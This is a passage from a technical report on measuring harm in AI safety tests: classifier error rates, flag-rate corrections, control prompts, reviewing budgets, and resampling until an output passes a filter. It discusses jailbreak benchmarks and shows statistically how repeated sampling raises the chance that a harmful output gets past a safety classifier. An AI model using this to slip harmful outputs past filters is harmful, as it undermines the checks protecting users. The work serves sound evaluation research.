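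Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a program can calculate directly from the model's token probabilities. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku that was closer to ordinary safety testing, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 outputs for each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 17 percentage points.

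Another problem with repeated sampling is that the ten highest estimates tend to be too high. If 1,000 prompts all had a flag rate of 1% and the tester drew 100 outputs from each, the highest observed rate would usually be 5% or 6%. A tester can reduce this error by drawing new outputs for the top prompts before fitting the line.

The forecast also assumes that the test prompts and the deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt their prompts to the model and that users find new uses for it. They tested extrapolation by at most three orders of magnitude. A forecast for a deployment with billions of prompts would require the straight line to continue much further, and ten points from one test set aren't enough to establish that it does.

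Angell and colleagues also predict the worst probability among new prompts, but they do so directly from the observed distribution, without fitting a line. Their predictions were accurate when they used a random 30% of 7,725 rewordings to predict the other 70%. Each request had 25 rewordings, so almost every request must have appeared in both parts. The result therefore shows that the method can predict new wordings of requests already sampled, which is easier than predicting new requests.

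### A lower bound that needs no confidence level

Nazeri and colleagues avoid extrapolation by calculating a lower bound on the probability of harm for one prompt. The probability of a complete output is the product of its token probabilities, so a program can search for harmful outputs and add up their probabilities. The total can't exceed the true probability of harm, because any harmful outputs the search missed could only add to it. A poor search still gives a valid bound, though it may be far below the true probability.

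The method saves work by stopping as soon as the beginning of an output counts as harmful and adding the probability of every possible continuation at once. This requires a criterion under which harmful text stays harmful whatever follows. A list of forbidden words meets this requirement, and Nazeri and colleagues used one in their main experiments. A judge that reads the whole answer might not, since it could pass an output that starts to comply and then withdraws the advice. Errors in the criterion also make the bound less accurate. For example, a refusal that contained a listed word would count towards the bound.

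In one experiment with Llama 3.2 3B at temperature 1, ordinary sampling and a search were each allowed to generate 1,000 tokens. Sampling found no harmful outputs and gave a Clopper-Pearson interval of 0% to 5.2% for the probability of a harmful output. The search proved that this probability was at least 4 in 10 million. For a batch of 100 outputs, these two limits leave an aggregate rate anywhere between about 0.004% and 99.5%. The lower bound proves that the model can produce a flagged output, but the tester still needs a large clean sample to show that such outputs are rare.

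## Separating true flags from false ones

An aggregate flag rate counts true and false flags together, so it can't show by itself how many prompts led the model to produce harmful outputs. To separate the two, a tester has to measure the classifier's error rates or have people read outputs, preferably both.

Let p stand for the flag rate per output, counting true and false flags:

p = hs + (1 − h)f.

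If every prompt has the same h and the outputs are independent, the expected aggregate flag rate is 1 − (1 − p)^n, or in full

1 − (1 − hs − (1 − h)f)^n.

If 0.1% of outputs are harmful (h) and the classifier flags 80% of harmful outputs (s) and 1% of harmless ones (f), it flags at least one output in 66% of batches of 100 (n), but only 7.7% of all batches contain a true flag. If h differs between prompts, the tester has to apply the formula to each prompt and average the results.

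### Precision in larger batches

Call a flagged batch correct if at least one of its flags is true. When all prompts share one h, the precision of flagged batches is

(1 − (1 − hs)^n) / (1 − (1 − p)^n).

This does not necessarily fall as n grows, because each extra output is another chance of a true flag as well as a false one. The table uses s = 80% and f = 1% throughout.

| n | All prompts at h = 0.1% | All prompts at h = 1% | 20% of prompts at h = 5%, the rest at 0 |
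|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4% | 45% | 45% |
| 10 | 7.8% | 47% | 43% |
| 100 | 12% | 66% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 55% | Over 99.9% | 20% |

If every prompt has the same h, precision rises with n because every prompt eventually produces harm. At h = 1% and n = 1,000, almost every batch contains a true flag. The verdict is then nearly always correct, but the tester could have predicted it without running the classifier.

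In the last column, h also averages 1%, and precision starts at the same 45%. However, 80% of the prompts can only produce false flags. At n = 100, 63% of the batches from these prompts have a false flag, while nearly all the batches from the other prompts are already flagged. As n increases further, almost all the newly flagged batches come from prompts that can't produce harm, so precision falls towards 20%, the share of prompts that can.

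Models answer some harmful requests much more readily than others, so the last column is probably closer to a real benchmark. Very large batches make the problem worse. With 10,000 outputs per request, the number Angell and colleagues drew, even an f of 0.01% can be enough to flag most safe prompts.

### Correcting the flag rate per output

Solving the equation for p gives the harmful share:

h = (p − f) / (s − f).

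Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model judges. In the first example, the uncorrected flag rate p is 1.079%, more than ten times the true h of 0.1%. The correction recovers h as (1.079% − 1%) / (80% − 1%) = 0.1%.

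The raw rate can also be too low. Lee and colleagues show that false flags and misses cancel when the harmful share is f / (f + 1 − s), about 4.8% for this classifier. The raw rate overstates harm below that share and understates it above.

The correction is only as accurate as the measured error rates. Here it depends on a difference of 0.079 percentage points between p and f, both of which are at least 1%. If the tester had measured f as 0.9%, the estimated harmful share would be 0.23%, and at 1.1% it would be negative. Measuring f to within 0.1 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take about 38,000 labelled safe outputs.

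A poor classifier makes the denominator, s − f, small. A judge that flags 60% of harmful outputs and 40% of safe ones has a difference of only 20 points instead of 79, so the same error in p moves the estimate about four times as far. If s equals f, flags carry no information about harm and the formula divides by zero. When the judge's accuracy on each class falls from 90% to 60%, the correction needs about ten times as many labels before it reliably has less bias than the raw rate, according to Lee and colleagues' formula.

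A confidence interval therefore has to include the uncertainty in f and s. For N scored outputs, m₀ labelled safe outputs and m₁ labelled harmful ones, their approximate variance for the corrected estimate is

[p(1 − p)/N + (1 − h)²f(1 − f)/m₀ + h²s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)².

With N = 20,000, m₀ = 2,000 and m₁ = 200, the standard error in the example is 0.30 percentage points, three times the harmful share. About 90% of the variance comes from the uncertainty in f. Labelling more harmful outputs would barely reduce the error, because harm is so rare that h² is tiny. The formula assumes independent outputs. If the 20,000 outputs come from 200 prompts, the tester should replace the first term in the brackets with a variance estimated by bootstrapping over prompts.

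*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares this correction with prediction-powered inference, which doesn't divide by s − f. People label a random sample of the outputs, and the tester calculates how far the classifier's flag rate exceeds the human rate in that sample. The tester then subtracts this excess from the classifier's flag rate on all the other outputs. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate has a smaller variance than the corrected rate in large samples. With 2,000 labels, the standard error in the example would be about 0.24 points instead of 0.30.

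Prediction-powered inference needs labelled outputs that are representative of the test, including in the share that is harmful. Lee and colleagues show that the method can be biased when that share differs between the labelled set and the test. The Rogan-Gladen correction allows the share to differ, as long as s and f stay the same.

When harm is this rare, counting the harmful outputs among the 2,000 random labels works better than either method, with a standard error of 0.07 points. Both methods also use the classifier's verdicts, which add more noise than information here because false flags are ten times as common as harm. The classifier is more useful for choosing which outputs people read. It would flag about 216 of the 20,000 outputs, and a reader who checked them all would find about 16 of the 20 harmful ones.

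### Correcting the rate for a whole batch

The error rates have to match the level of the rate being corrected. If a tester puts the aggregate rate of 66.2% into the formula with the per-output values of f and s, the resulting estimate is 83%, although only 9.5% of batches contain harm.

At the batch level, the false-flag rate is F = 63.4%, and the sensitivity, which is the probability that a batch containing harm gets any flag, is 92.9%. The corrected rate is (66.2% − 63.4%) / (92.9% − 63.4%) = 9.5%, as expected.

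Batch sensitivity is high partly because a batch with a harmful output can still be flagged when the classifier misses that output but falsely flags a harmless one. Sensitivity also depends on n and on how many harmful outputs a batch with harm usually contains, so a value measured on one model may not apply to another. The difference between batch sensitivity and the batch false-positive rate is now under 30 points. At n = 1,000, both are almost 100%, and no correction can recover the share of batches with harm.

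Another approach is to correct each prompt's flag rate before compounding. The tester estimates the harmful share h_i of outputs for prompt i, compounds it to 1 − (1 − h_i)^n, and averages over prompts. This would be correct if the tester knew each h_i exactly, but compounding magnifies small errors in the estimates.

Suppose a tester samples 100 outputs per prompt from a model that never produces harm, using a classifier with a false-positive rate (f) of 1% and a sensitivity (s) of 80%. Some prompts will get two false flags by chance. Their corrected harmful share is 1.3%, which implies that 72% of batches of 100 outputs contain harm. Other prompts get no flags, and the tester has to raise their negative estimates to zero, so they can't offset the overestimates. On average, this method reports that about 21% of batches contain harm, even though the tester used the exact values of f and s.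 With 10,000 sampled outputs per prompt, it would still report about 5% for batches of 100.

Differences in the false-flag rate between prompts add to the error. If the classifier wrongly flags 10% of the outputs for one safe prompt, correcting with the average f of 1% gives that prompt an estimated harmful share of 11%. It is usually better to average the flag rates over prompts first and then correct the batch rate, using a false-flag rate measured on whole batches.

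### Safe prompts as a control

The simplest way to measure F is to run safe prompts through the same test, with the same model, temperature, classifier, threshold and n, and calculate the share of prompts with at least one flag. If the outputs are safe, this share estimates F. It reflects any dependence between outputs from the same prompt, so the tester doesn't need a value for ρ.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that choosing among many responses can amplify false positives, so checking an evaluator on single responses isn't enough and the whole procedure should be tested.

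The control rate also gives an estimate of T, the share of benchmark batches with at least one true flag. A batch has no flag only if it has neither a true flag nor a false one. If the two are unrelated, an aggregate rate of A implies

1 − A = (1 − T)(1 − F), so T = (A − F) / (1 − F).

In the population where 20% of prompts have h = 5%, A is 70.6% and F is 63.4% at n = 100. The formula correctly gives T = 19.7%, and it doesn't require all prompts to have the same h.

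But the estimate is very uncertain when F is high. With 200 benchmark prompts and 200 control prompts, its standard error is about 12 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from zero to about 42%. The stricter threshold from the earlier example (f = 0.05% and s = 39%) lowers T to about 17% because the classifier misses more harm, but it also reduces the standard error to about 3 points. A tester should use a stricter threshold to remove most false flags and the control prompts to account for the rest.

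As with calibration sets, easy control prompts such as recipe questions would probably make F too low, and therefore T too high. Better controls would be harmless questions on the same subjects as the prompts being tested, such as how a lock works or why two cleaning products are dangerous together. People should also read a sample of the flagged control outputs, since some of those flags could be true.

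Even with a well-chosen control, T comes out too low if the prompts that elicit harmful outputs are also the ones the classifier most often misjudges. True and false flags then occur in the same batches more often than the formula assumes.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend a different control for testing attacks, in which the tester sends the original harmful request as many times as the attacked version. This shows how much the attack adds beyond the effect of repeated asking. It doesn't measure F, because the original request may also produce truly harmful outputs.

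### Checking flags by hand

Nguyen and colleagues' repeated-asking experiment had no safe-prompt control, but their manual review gives a rough upper limit on the precision of flagged batches. They informally estimated that 42% of the requests (21 of 50) succeeded. The refusal check counted all 50 as successes, the fine-tuned classifier counted 40, and the stricter Qwen3 judge counted 25.

Even if each evaluator flagged all 21 requests, precision would be at most 42% for the refusal check, 53% for the classifier and 84% for the Qwen3 judge. Nguyen and colleagues found that the manual review largely agreed with the Qwen3 judge on the cases the judge had counted as successes. This agreement supports the judge's precision but provides little information about how much harm the judge missed.

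*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports a much larger audit. The researchers used five attack methods to send 100 harmful requests to four open-weight models. People labelled 6,642 of the outputs on a scale from 1 for an explicit refusal to 5 for full compliance, with 3 or more counting as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves and hired labellers for the rest. When they reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments, they agreed with the labellers on whether the output was harmful in 95% of cases.

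They then compared the labels with four judges' verdicts on 2,746 of the outputs, chosen so that each pairing of model and attack had equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The HarmBench judge, for example, correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to direct requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

Moving the threshold didn't solve the problem. On outputs from Llama-3.1-8B, one judge, JailJudge, scored a harmful output above a harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Random scoring would give 50%. No threshold can separate harmful from harmless outputs well when their scores overlap this much.

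However, the researchers only had people label outputs that another judge, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, had already flagged. They did this because most attack attempts fail, and labelling thousands of obvious refusals would have used up their budget. As a result, every harmless output in the audit was one that this judge had wrongly flagged.

This selection could make a good judge score close to chance. Suppose a second judge recognises nearly all ordinary refusals and flags 90% of harmful outputs, but repeats 80% of the first judge's false flags. On a balanced set of pre-flagged outputs, it would correctly classify 90% of the harmful ones and 20% of the harmless ones, for an accuracy of 55%. The audit's figures therefore measure judges' accuracy only on flagged outputs. The audit also can't show how many harmful outputs the first judge missed.

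*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) reports much better results for one dedicated safety classifier, which had a precision of 83.5% and a sensitivity of 97.4% on 596 human-labelled outputs from the HarmBench validation set. General-purpose models prompted to act as judges had sensitivities of only 6% to 65%. The pre-flagging in the Coin Flip audit probably explains part of the difference between its results and the dedicated classifier's, but the two studies also used different judges and outputs.

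The audit's data should also give the first judge's precision, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the figures inconsistently. It gives 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but by those counts the harmful share is 22%. The paper also reports that the number of outputs falls as the harm score rises from 1 to 5, which fits the counts. But it describes the split as relatively balanced, which fits neither the counts nor the percentages. The paper's 2026 ICML listing has the same total of 6,642 labels, but the abstract there doesn't give the split. Until the researchers correct the figures, neither 22% nor 78% is a safe value for the judge's precision.

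### Scaling a success rate by precision

The Coin Flip audit also corrected reported attack success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it.

The multiplication works if every flagged batch contains exactly one flag and the tester measured precision on flags of that kind. This is roughly true when sampling stops at the first flag. If a batch contains several flags, one true flag is enough to make the verdict correct, so batch precision can differ from single-flag precision.

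In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) had people check flagged outputs and found a precision of 59% for single outputs and 54% where the judge had flagged only one of k sampled outputs. If each flag had a 59% chance of being true, independently of the others, at least one of two flags would be true 83% of the time, and at least one of three 93% of the time. Multiplying the aggregate flag rate by 59% would then understate the success rate.

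But scaling by precision can also overstate it. At s = 80%, f = 1% and an average h of 1%, the precision of a single flag is 45% whether or not the prompts share the same h, but the results at n = 100 are very different between the two cases.

| Harmful share across prompts | Aggregate flag rate | Rate multiplied by precision | Batches with a true flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts at 1% | 84% | 37% | 55% |
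| 20% of prompts at 5%, the rest at 0 | 71% | 32% | 20% |

Scaling gives too low a rate when all prompts share one h, because the true flags are spread over many batches. It gives too high a rate when only 20% of prompts can produce harm. The batches from those prompts contain several true flags each, while the false flags are scattered over the other batches. The repeated true flags raise per-output precision without increasing the number of correctly flagged batches.

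Precision also depends on how common harm is. With s and f unchanged, this classifier's precision is 90% at h = 10% and 7.4% at h = 0.1%. Precision measured on an attack that often succeeds would therefore be far too high for one that rarely does.

### Collecting several flags per request

The Coin Flip researchers recommend collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first. For attacks that sample many outputs, they found that a single flag gave very low confidence that the model had produced anything harmful.

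Their advice works well if false flags are spread evenly. At f = 1%, 63% of safe batches of 100 contain at least one flag, but only 1.8% contain four or more. In the population where 20% of prompts have h = 5%, requiring four flags still catches 73% of the prompts that can produce harm and raises batch precision from 28% to 91%.

The same rule barely reduces the share of safe batches with false alarms if false flags are concentrated on a few prompts. In the earlier example, where f is 10% for one-tenth of safe prompts and zero for the rest, the classifier gives at least one false flag to 10.0% of batches and at least four to 9.9%. Several flags show that something about the prompt repeatedly triggers the classifier, but that could be a harmless chemistry topic it often misclassifies.

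A four-flag rule also misses rare harm. If every prompt has h = 0.1%, the rule flags 2.3% of batches, compared with 1.8% for a model that never produces harm. Someone looking for rare failures should collect the extra flagged outputs for people to read, but not require several flags to count a prompt.

### Error rates that don't carry over

All of these corrections assume that f and s are the same on the test as on the labelled outputs. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly this assumption can fail. It reports tests of eight open-weight models on 264 harmful prompts, first unchanged and then with attacks. A group of language-model judges flagged 11.08% of responses to the unchanged prompts and 18.65% of responses under attack.

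On human-labelled responses, the same judges flagged 37.9% of the safe ones and missed 16.4% of the hazardous ones. This was the best balance among the judge combinations the researchers tried, and they deliberately favoured false flags over misses. If f were 37.9% in a test with ten independent safe outputs per prompt, 99% of safe prompts would get at least one flag.

With f = 37.9% and s = 83.6%, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives impossible harmful shares of about −59% for unchanged prompts and −42% under attack. If the judges had flagged 37.9% of safe responses, they would have flagged at least 37.9% of all responses, but the observed rates were lower. The measured f therefore can't apply to the benchmark's responses as a whole.

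One likely reason is that the labelled set differed from the test. It contained 859 responses from 15 prompts, ten attacks and 12 models, but none from two attacks that the benchmark added later. Maple and colleagues say that people and judges both find responses to attacks harder to assess. The labels are also uncertain. Nine people labelled a first set of 40 responses, with an agreement score of 0.88 on the final verdict, but one person labelled the rest.

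Small differences in presentation can also change error rates. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) found that changes that didn't affect an output's safety could raise a judge's miss rate by as much as 24 percentage points. If such a change lowered s from 80% to 56%, a tester who still corrected the flag rate using 80% would underestimate the harmful share by about 30%.

To reduce the effect of judge error, Maple and colleagues grade each model relative to a reference model. They divide the model's unsafe-response rate by the reference model's, and rate a ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 as "Good" and a ratio of 3 or more as "Poor". Because the same judges score both models, the division is meant to cancel some of the error common to both rates. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that errors may differ between models, attacks and types of harm, and so may not cancel evenly.

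The false-flag rate f doesn't cancel in a ratio of flag rates, even when it is the same for every model. Suppose the reference model has h = 1%, another model has h = 4%, and the judges have s = 80% and f = 10% for both. The true ratio is 4, which would be graded "Poor". The flag rates are 10.7% and 12.8%, so the observed ratio is 1.2, which is graded "Good". Shared false flags push every ratio towards 1. Shared misses do cancel if there are no false flags, because each flag rate is then h times the same s.

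A difference between two rates handles shared false flags better. The measured difference equals (s − f) times the true difference, so here a true gap of 3 points appears as 2.1. The benchmark also reports such a difference, the 7.57-point rise in unsafe responses under attack. But if responses to attacks are harder to judge, f may rise along with the true rate of harm, and some of those 7.57 points could be extra false flags.

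### Scoring again and adding judges

Scoring an output again helps if the classifier's error was random. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags a safe output 1% of the time, independently on each scoring. If the tester scores each output three times and takes the majority verdict, f falls to 0.03%, and F for a batch of 100 falls from 63% to 2.9%. If misses are random too, s rises from 80% to 90%.

Repeated scoring can't correct an error caused by the text itself. Suppose the judge always flags 0.5% of safe outputs because of their wording, and has a random 0.5% chance of flagging any other safe output. With a single scoring, f is still about 1%. Taking the majority of three scorings now lowers F only from 63% to 40%, and even a thousand scorings couldn't bring it below 39%.

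Adding a different judge can remove errors that only the first judge makes. If two judges each have f = 1% with independent errors, and the tester requires both to flag an output, F for a batch of 100 is 1%. With a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, F is 26%, and if they make exactly the same errors, it is 63%. Requiring both flags also lowers sensitivity. With independent misses, s would fall from 80% to 64%.

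The Coin Flip audit suggests that safety judges share many errors. Averaging their scores didn't clearly bring them into line with the human ratings, and on several requests the judges were almost unanimous but consistently wrong. The audit also measured each judge's accuracy on outputs that all the others had misclassified. For three of the judges, it was 17% to 30%, down from 51% to 59% overall.

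If the judges' errors were independent and each judge was equally accurate on harmful and harmless outputs, its accuracy should have stayed about the same. Some of the drop could come from all the judges tending to flag too much, which would also make them wrong about the same harmless outputs. Selecting outputs that StrongREJECT had misclassified probably makes the overlap in errors look larger than it would on ordinary outputs. But a tester who adds judges to check flagged outputs faces the same selection, since the added judges see only what the first judge flagged.

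The tester needs human labels to identify errors that all the judges share. The safe-prompt control still helps because the measured F includes shared false flags, provided that the control prompts trigger them as often as the benchmark prompts do.

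## Reading only the highest-scoring output

A reviewer who can't read a whole batch may read only the output with the highest harm score. The batch verdict depends on that score, but the score overstates how harmful the output is. In a large batch, the highest-scoring output may even be safe while a harmful one goes unread.

### Why the top score is too high

Each score reflects an output's true severity plus some error by the classifier. Choosing the highest score favours outputs with large positive errors. Suppose all 100 outputs in a batch are equally harmless and the errors follow a standard normal distribution. The average error is zero, but the expected highest error is about 2.5 standard deviations, compared with 1.5 for a batch of 10 and 3.9 for a batch of 10,000. A tester who samples more outputs should therefore expect a higher top score, even if every output is harmless.

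The exaggeration is smaller when the outputs really differ in severity. If severity and error are both normally distributed with the same variance, the highest of 100 scores is above the mean score by about 3.5 times the error's standard deviation. On average, half of that excess is real severity and half is error.

Calibrating the threshold on batch maxima accounts for this inflation in the decision to flag the batch, but it doesn't make the top score a fair measure of severity.

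### Does the harmful output get the top score?

The classifier in the earlier example gives harmful outputs scores that are three standard deviations higher on average, and ranks a harmful output above a safe one 98% of the time. But if a batch contains only one harmful output, that output has to outscore all n − 1 safe ones to come top. If it scores x, this happens with probability Φ(x)^(n−1), where Φ(x) is the probability that a safe output scores below x. Averaging over the possible values of x gives

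P(the harmful output has the top score) = ∫ φ(x − 3) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx,

where φ is the standard normal density. The integral has no simple solution, so the table gives numerical values. The other columns show the chance that the top output is harmful when exactly 1% of the batch is.

| n | One harmful output | 1% harmful | 1% harmful, safe scores 1.5 times as spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68% | 68% | 26% |
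| 1,000 | 41% | 97% | 34% |
| 10,000 | 21% | 99.9% | 33% |

A lone harmful output is harder to find in a larger batch because the highest safe score rises. At n = 10,000 that score averages 3.9, well above the harmful output's average of 3. If the number of harmful outputs grows with n, their highest score rises too. The highest of 100 harmful scores averages 5.5, so a safe output almost never has the top score.

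The last column shows how much this depends on the spread of the scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats top-score selection as a competition between the upper tails of two score distributions. The paper studies correct and incorrect answers, but the same mathematics applies to harmful and safe outputs. If both groups have normally distributed scores with equal spread, the top score almost always comes from the group with the higher mean when n is large enough. If the spreads differ, it almost always comes from the group with the wider spread when n is large enough, whatever the means. In the last column, the chance that the top output is harmful would therefore fall towards zero in very large batches.

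Yano and colleagues also used six reward models (models trained to score answers) to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. A safety classifier could have the same weakness if it gives a few harmless texts extremely high scores.

Another problem is that coarse scores let several outputs tie for the top. Iyengar (2026) shows in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that if ties are broken at random, the precision of top-score selection approaches the precision of the classifier's maximum score as the batch grows. Suppose a classifier gives its maximum score to half of harmful outputs and 1% of safe ones, and 1% of outputs are harmful. In a large batch, the selected output is then harmful only about 34% of the time, and drawing more outputs won't improve that.

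If the reviewer reads the top output and finds it safe, the rest of the batch may still contain a harmful one. For the earlier model with h = 0.1%, 9.5% of batches of 100 contain a harmful output. If the scores of safe and harmful outputs are normally distributed with equal spread, finding the top output safe lowers the probability that the batch contains a harmful output to about 3%.

### Dividing a reviewing budget

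Reading a few more outputs from the top of each batch helps a lot at first. When a batch of 100 contains one harmful output, it is among the top three 85% of the time, the top five 90% and the top ten 95%. These figures hold only if the classifier ranks outputs as well as the example assumes, and a reviewer can't check that by reading only high-scoring outputs.

The reviewer should therefore also read a random sample of the remaining outputs. Any harmful outputs in the sample that scored below the threshold are classifier misses. If the sample contains no harmful outputs, the earlier shortcut, 3 divided by the sample size, gives a 95% upper bound on the harmful share of the remaining outputs.

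That bound determines how to divide the budget. Let R be the number of outputs that reviewers can read, b the number of batches and g the largest harmful share they are willing to leave undetected in the remainder. The random sample needs about r = 3/g outputs, which leaves

k = (R − r) / b

top outputs to read from each batch. For a benchmark of 200 prompts with 100 outputs each and g = 0.5%, r is 600.

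| Budget R | Random sample r | Top outputs per batch k | Chance that a lone harmful output is in the top k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 600 (75%) | 1 | 68% |
| 1,600 | 600 (38%) | 5 | 90% |
| 2,600 | 600 (23%) | 10 | 95% |

The required random sample doesn't grow with the number of batches, so its share of the budget falls as the budget grows. Going from k = 5 to k = 10 takes another 1,000 readings and gains only five percentage points. Adding those readings to the random sample instead would lower its bound from 0.5% to about 0.19%, which is probably a better use if the classifier is new or the model has changed. If the budget doesn't cover k = 1, reviewers can read the top outputs from a random selection of batches and estimate the rate from those.

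Reviewers can spread the sample evenly by taking three of the remaining outputs from each batch. The bound still holds if harmful outputs are concentrated in a few batches, because spreading the sample evenly does not raise the chance that it misses every harmful output.

A clean sample still can't show that the aggregate rate is low. With k = 5, the remainder contains 19,000 outputs, and 0.5% of them is 95. If each were in a different batch, nearly half the batches could contain harm that nobody had read. The sample is better for detecting a kind of harm that the classifier fails to recognise. If that failure left 2% of the remainder harmful, 600 random outputs would include about 12 harmful ones.

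When the random sample does contain harmful outputs, reviewers can estimate how many they missed. Suppose they find 40 harmful outputs among the 1,000 top-ranked ones and 3 among the 600 random ones. The remainder then contains an estimated 95 harmful outputs, so the top-ranked outputs included only about 30% of the total. This estimate is very imprecise because it rests on three cases. The 95% interval for the number in the remainder runs from about 20 to 280.

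To report severity, the tester needs a measurement that wasn't used to select the output, preferably a rating by someone who hasn't seen the score. Shuffling the top-ranked outputs together with random ones also helps, so that raters don't expect the worst. A second score from the same classifier isn't enough, because it will repeat any error that the text itself causes.

Selection bias can also return if the tester reports the highest of the fresh ratings. If five equally severe outputs each get one fresh rating, the highest will overstate severity by about 1.2 standard deviations of the rating error, on average. The tester can avoid this by deciding in advance to report either the fresh rating of the output that originally ranked first or the fresh ratings of all k outputs.

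### Choosing a safe output for the user

A developer can also use the classifier to choose which output a user sees. Some systems draw n outputs and show the one with the lowest harm score, while others keep drawing until an output passes. In both cases, the dangerous error is scoring a harmful output too low.

An output passes with probability w = h(1 − s) + (1 − h)(1 − f). If a system shows the first output that passes and makes at most n attempts, it shows the user a harmful one with probability

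[h(1 − s) / w] × [1 − (1 − w)^n].

Iyengar proves the equivalent formula for correct answers. The first factor is the harmful share of the outputs that pass, and drawing more samples doesn't change it. The second is the chance that any output passes, which rises with n. So more attempts can only increase the chance that the user sees a harmful output.

Suppose an attack makes a model comply 90% of the time, and the classifier has s = 90% and f = 1%. With one attempt, a harmful output reaches the user 9% of the time. This rises to 31% with up to five attempts and to 48% with no limit. The classifier stops most harmful outputs, but the model produces so few safe ones that nearly half of the outputs that pass are harmful.

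An output is also more likely to be harmful if it passes after more rejections. Suppose 10% of prompts are attacks like this one and the rest have h = 1%. Only 1% of the outputs that pass on the first draw are harmful, compared with 23% on the second and 48% on the fifth. By the fifth draw, nearly all the ordinary prompts have an answer, and almost every prompt still being resampled is an attack. If the system refused after the first flag, users would see a harmful output for 1.0% of prompts, compared with 4.9% if it resampled without limit, but it would refuse about 2% of ordinary prompts.

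Picking the output with the lowest score can also backfire if harmful outputs have more variable scores. Suppose 20% of outputs are harmful, and their scores average three standard deviations higher than those of safe outputs but vary twice as much. Choosing the lowest-scoring of ten outputs reduces the chance of showing a harmful one from 20% to 3.6%. With 100 outputs, the chance rises to 7.6%, and with 1,000 it is back at 20%, because by then some harmful outputs score extremely low.

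Yano and colleagues propose stopping early in such cases. Their rule estimates when the more variable group catches up as

exp(gap between the means² / (2 × difference between the standard deviations²)).

Here the rule gives 90 outputs, although risk is lowest with between five and ten. The rule is a large-sample approximation and leaves out how common each group is, so a developer should treat its result as a warning sign, not as the best n.

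Improving the check on each output reduces misses. In the 2026 workshop version of *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, six checkers judged each response from the customer-service bot, and the bot tried again unless at least four approved. In the main run, the bot generated 1,137 responses, of which 168 (about 15%) were unsafe. The checkers stopped 136 of those and wrongly rejected only one safe response. Of the 1,000 approved responses, 32 (3.2%) still revealed the passcode. Without the checkers, the bot had revealed it in 11 of 50 responses (22%), but that small sample probably overstated the starting rate.

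The paper proves that enough checkers and a suitable approval threshold can make the share of unsafe responses as small as desired, if some safe response gets approved more often than any unsafe one. It also acknowledges that nobody can fully guarantee that condition when the number of possible responses is so large. If the checkers approve one unsafe response more often than any safe one, demanding more approvals will favour the unsafe response.

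### Lessons from coding and mathematics

Most of the evidence on resampling comes from coding and mathematics, where researchers can later find out whether an answer that passed was right. They call the checking program a verifier, and a "false positive" is a wrong answer that passes it. This corresponds to a miss by a safety classifier.

In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) sampled 256 solutions per problem from Minerva, a Google model for quantitative problems, and automatically checked only the final answers. Majority voting failed on 270 problems where just one solution had the right answer, and they read 25 of those solutions by hand. They estimated a false-positive rate of roughly 30%, compared with 8% in a separate check of single solutions.

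The 30% figure is uncertain. The three categories labelled as false positives add up to 40%, or ten of the 25 solutions, and one category covers solutions whose reasoning was right apart from a minor mistake. With only 25 solutions, the 95% interval around 40% runs from about 21% to 61%. The audit was also deliberately limited to the hardest cases. About 1,730 other problems had a right answer among the 256 samples but not as the majority choice, and their false-positive rate could well be lower.

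In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied the same problem in code. They let models retry programming tasks until a solution passed a benchmark's original tests, then checked it with a much larger set of hidden tests. A larger share of the weaker models' passing solutions were wrong. For some models, this share was so large that even unlimited retries couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

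They also found that this share rose with the number of attempts. Models solved easy tasks quickly, so later attempts were mostly on hard ones. Their fitted values for Llama 3.1 8B imply that about 16% of solutions passing on the first attempt are wrong, compared with 58% of those passing on the third. When they set the harm of a wrong solution at four times the benefit of a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computing was free. When they set the harm high enough, it was best not to try at all.

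Later work supports the main result. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked answers that a verifier had passed and found more false positives on problems that needed more attempts. Language-model judges underestimated the false-positive problem. Iyengar's formula confirms that the verifier's precision limits accept-or-reject selection, no matter how many answers a model produces.

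Bay and Yearick measured the gap between generating a correct answer and selecting it. For 88% of 500 mathematics problems, at least one of 256 attempts was correct, but the most common answer was correct for only 45%. A perfect scorer could reach 88%, but a real scorer's accuracy depends on how well it ranks the answers. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that most studies of best-of-n selection nevertheless assume an accurate verifier.

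Iyengar measured the share of wrong solutions that pass and found that it rises with a model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o on one coding benchmark. Stroebl and colleagues compared a different quantity, the share of passing solutions that are wrong. The two results are compatible because a strong model makes fewer mistakes, but its mistakes can be harder to detect.

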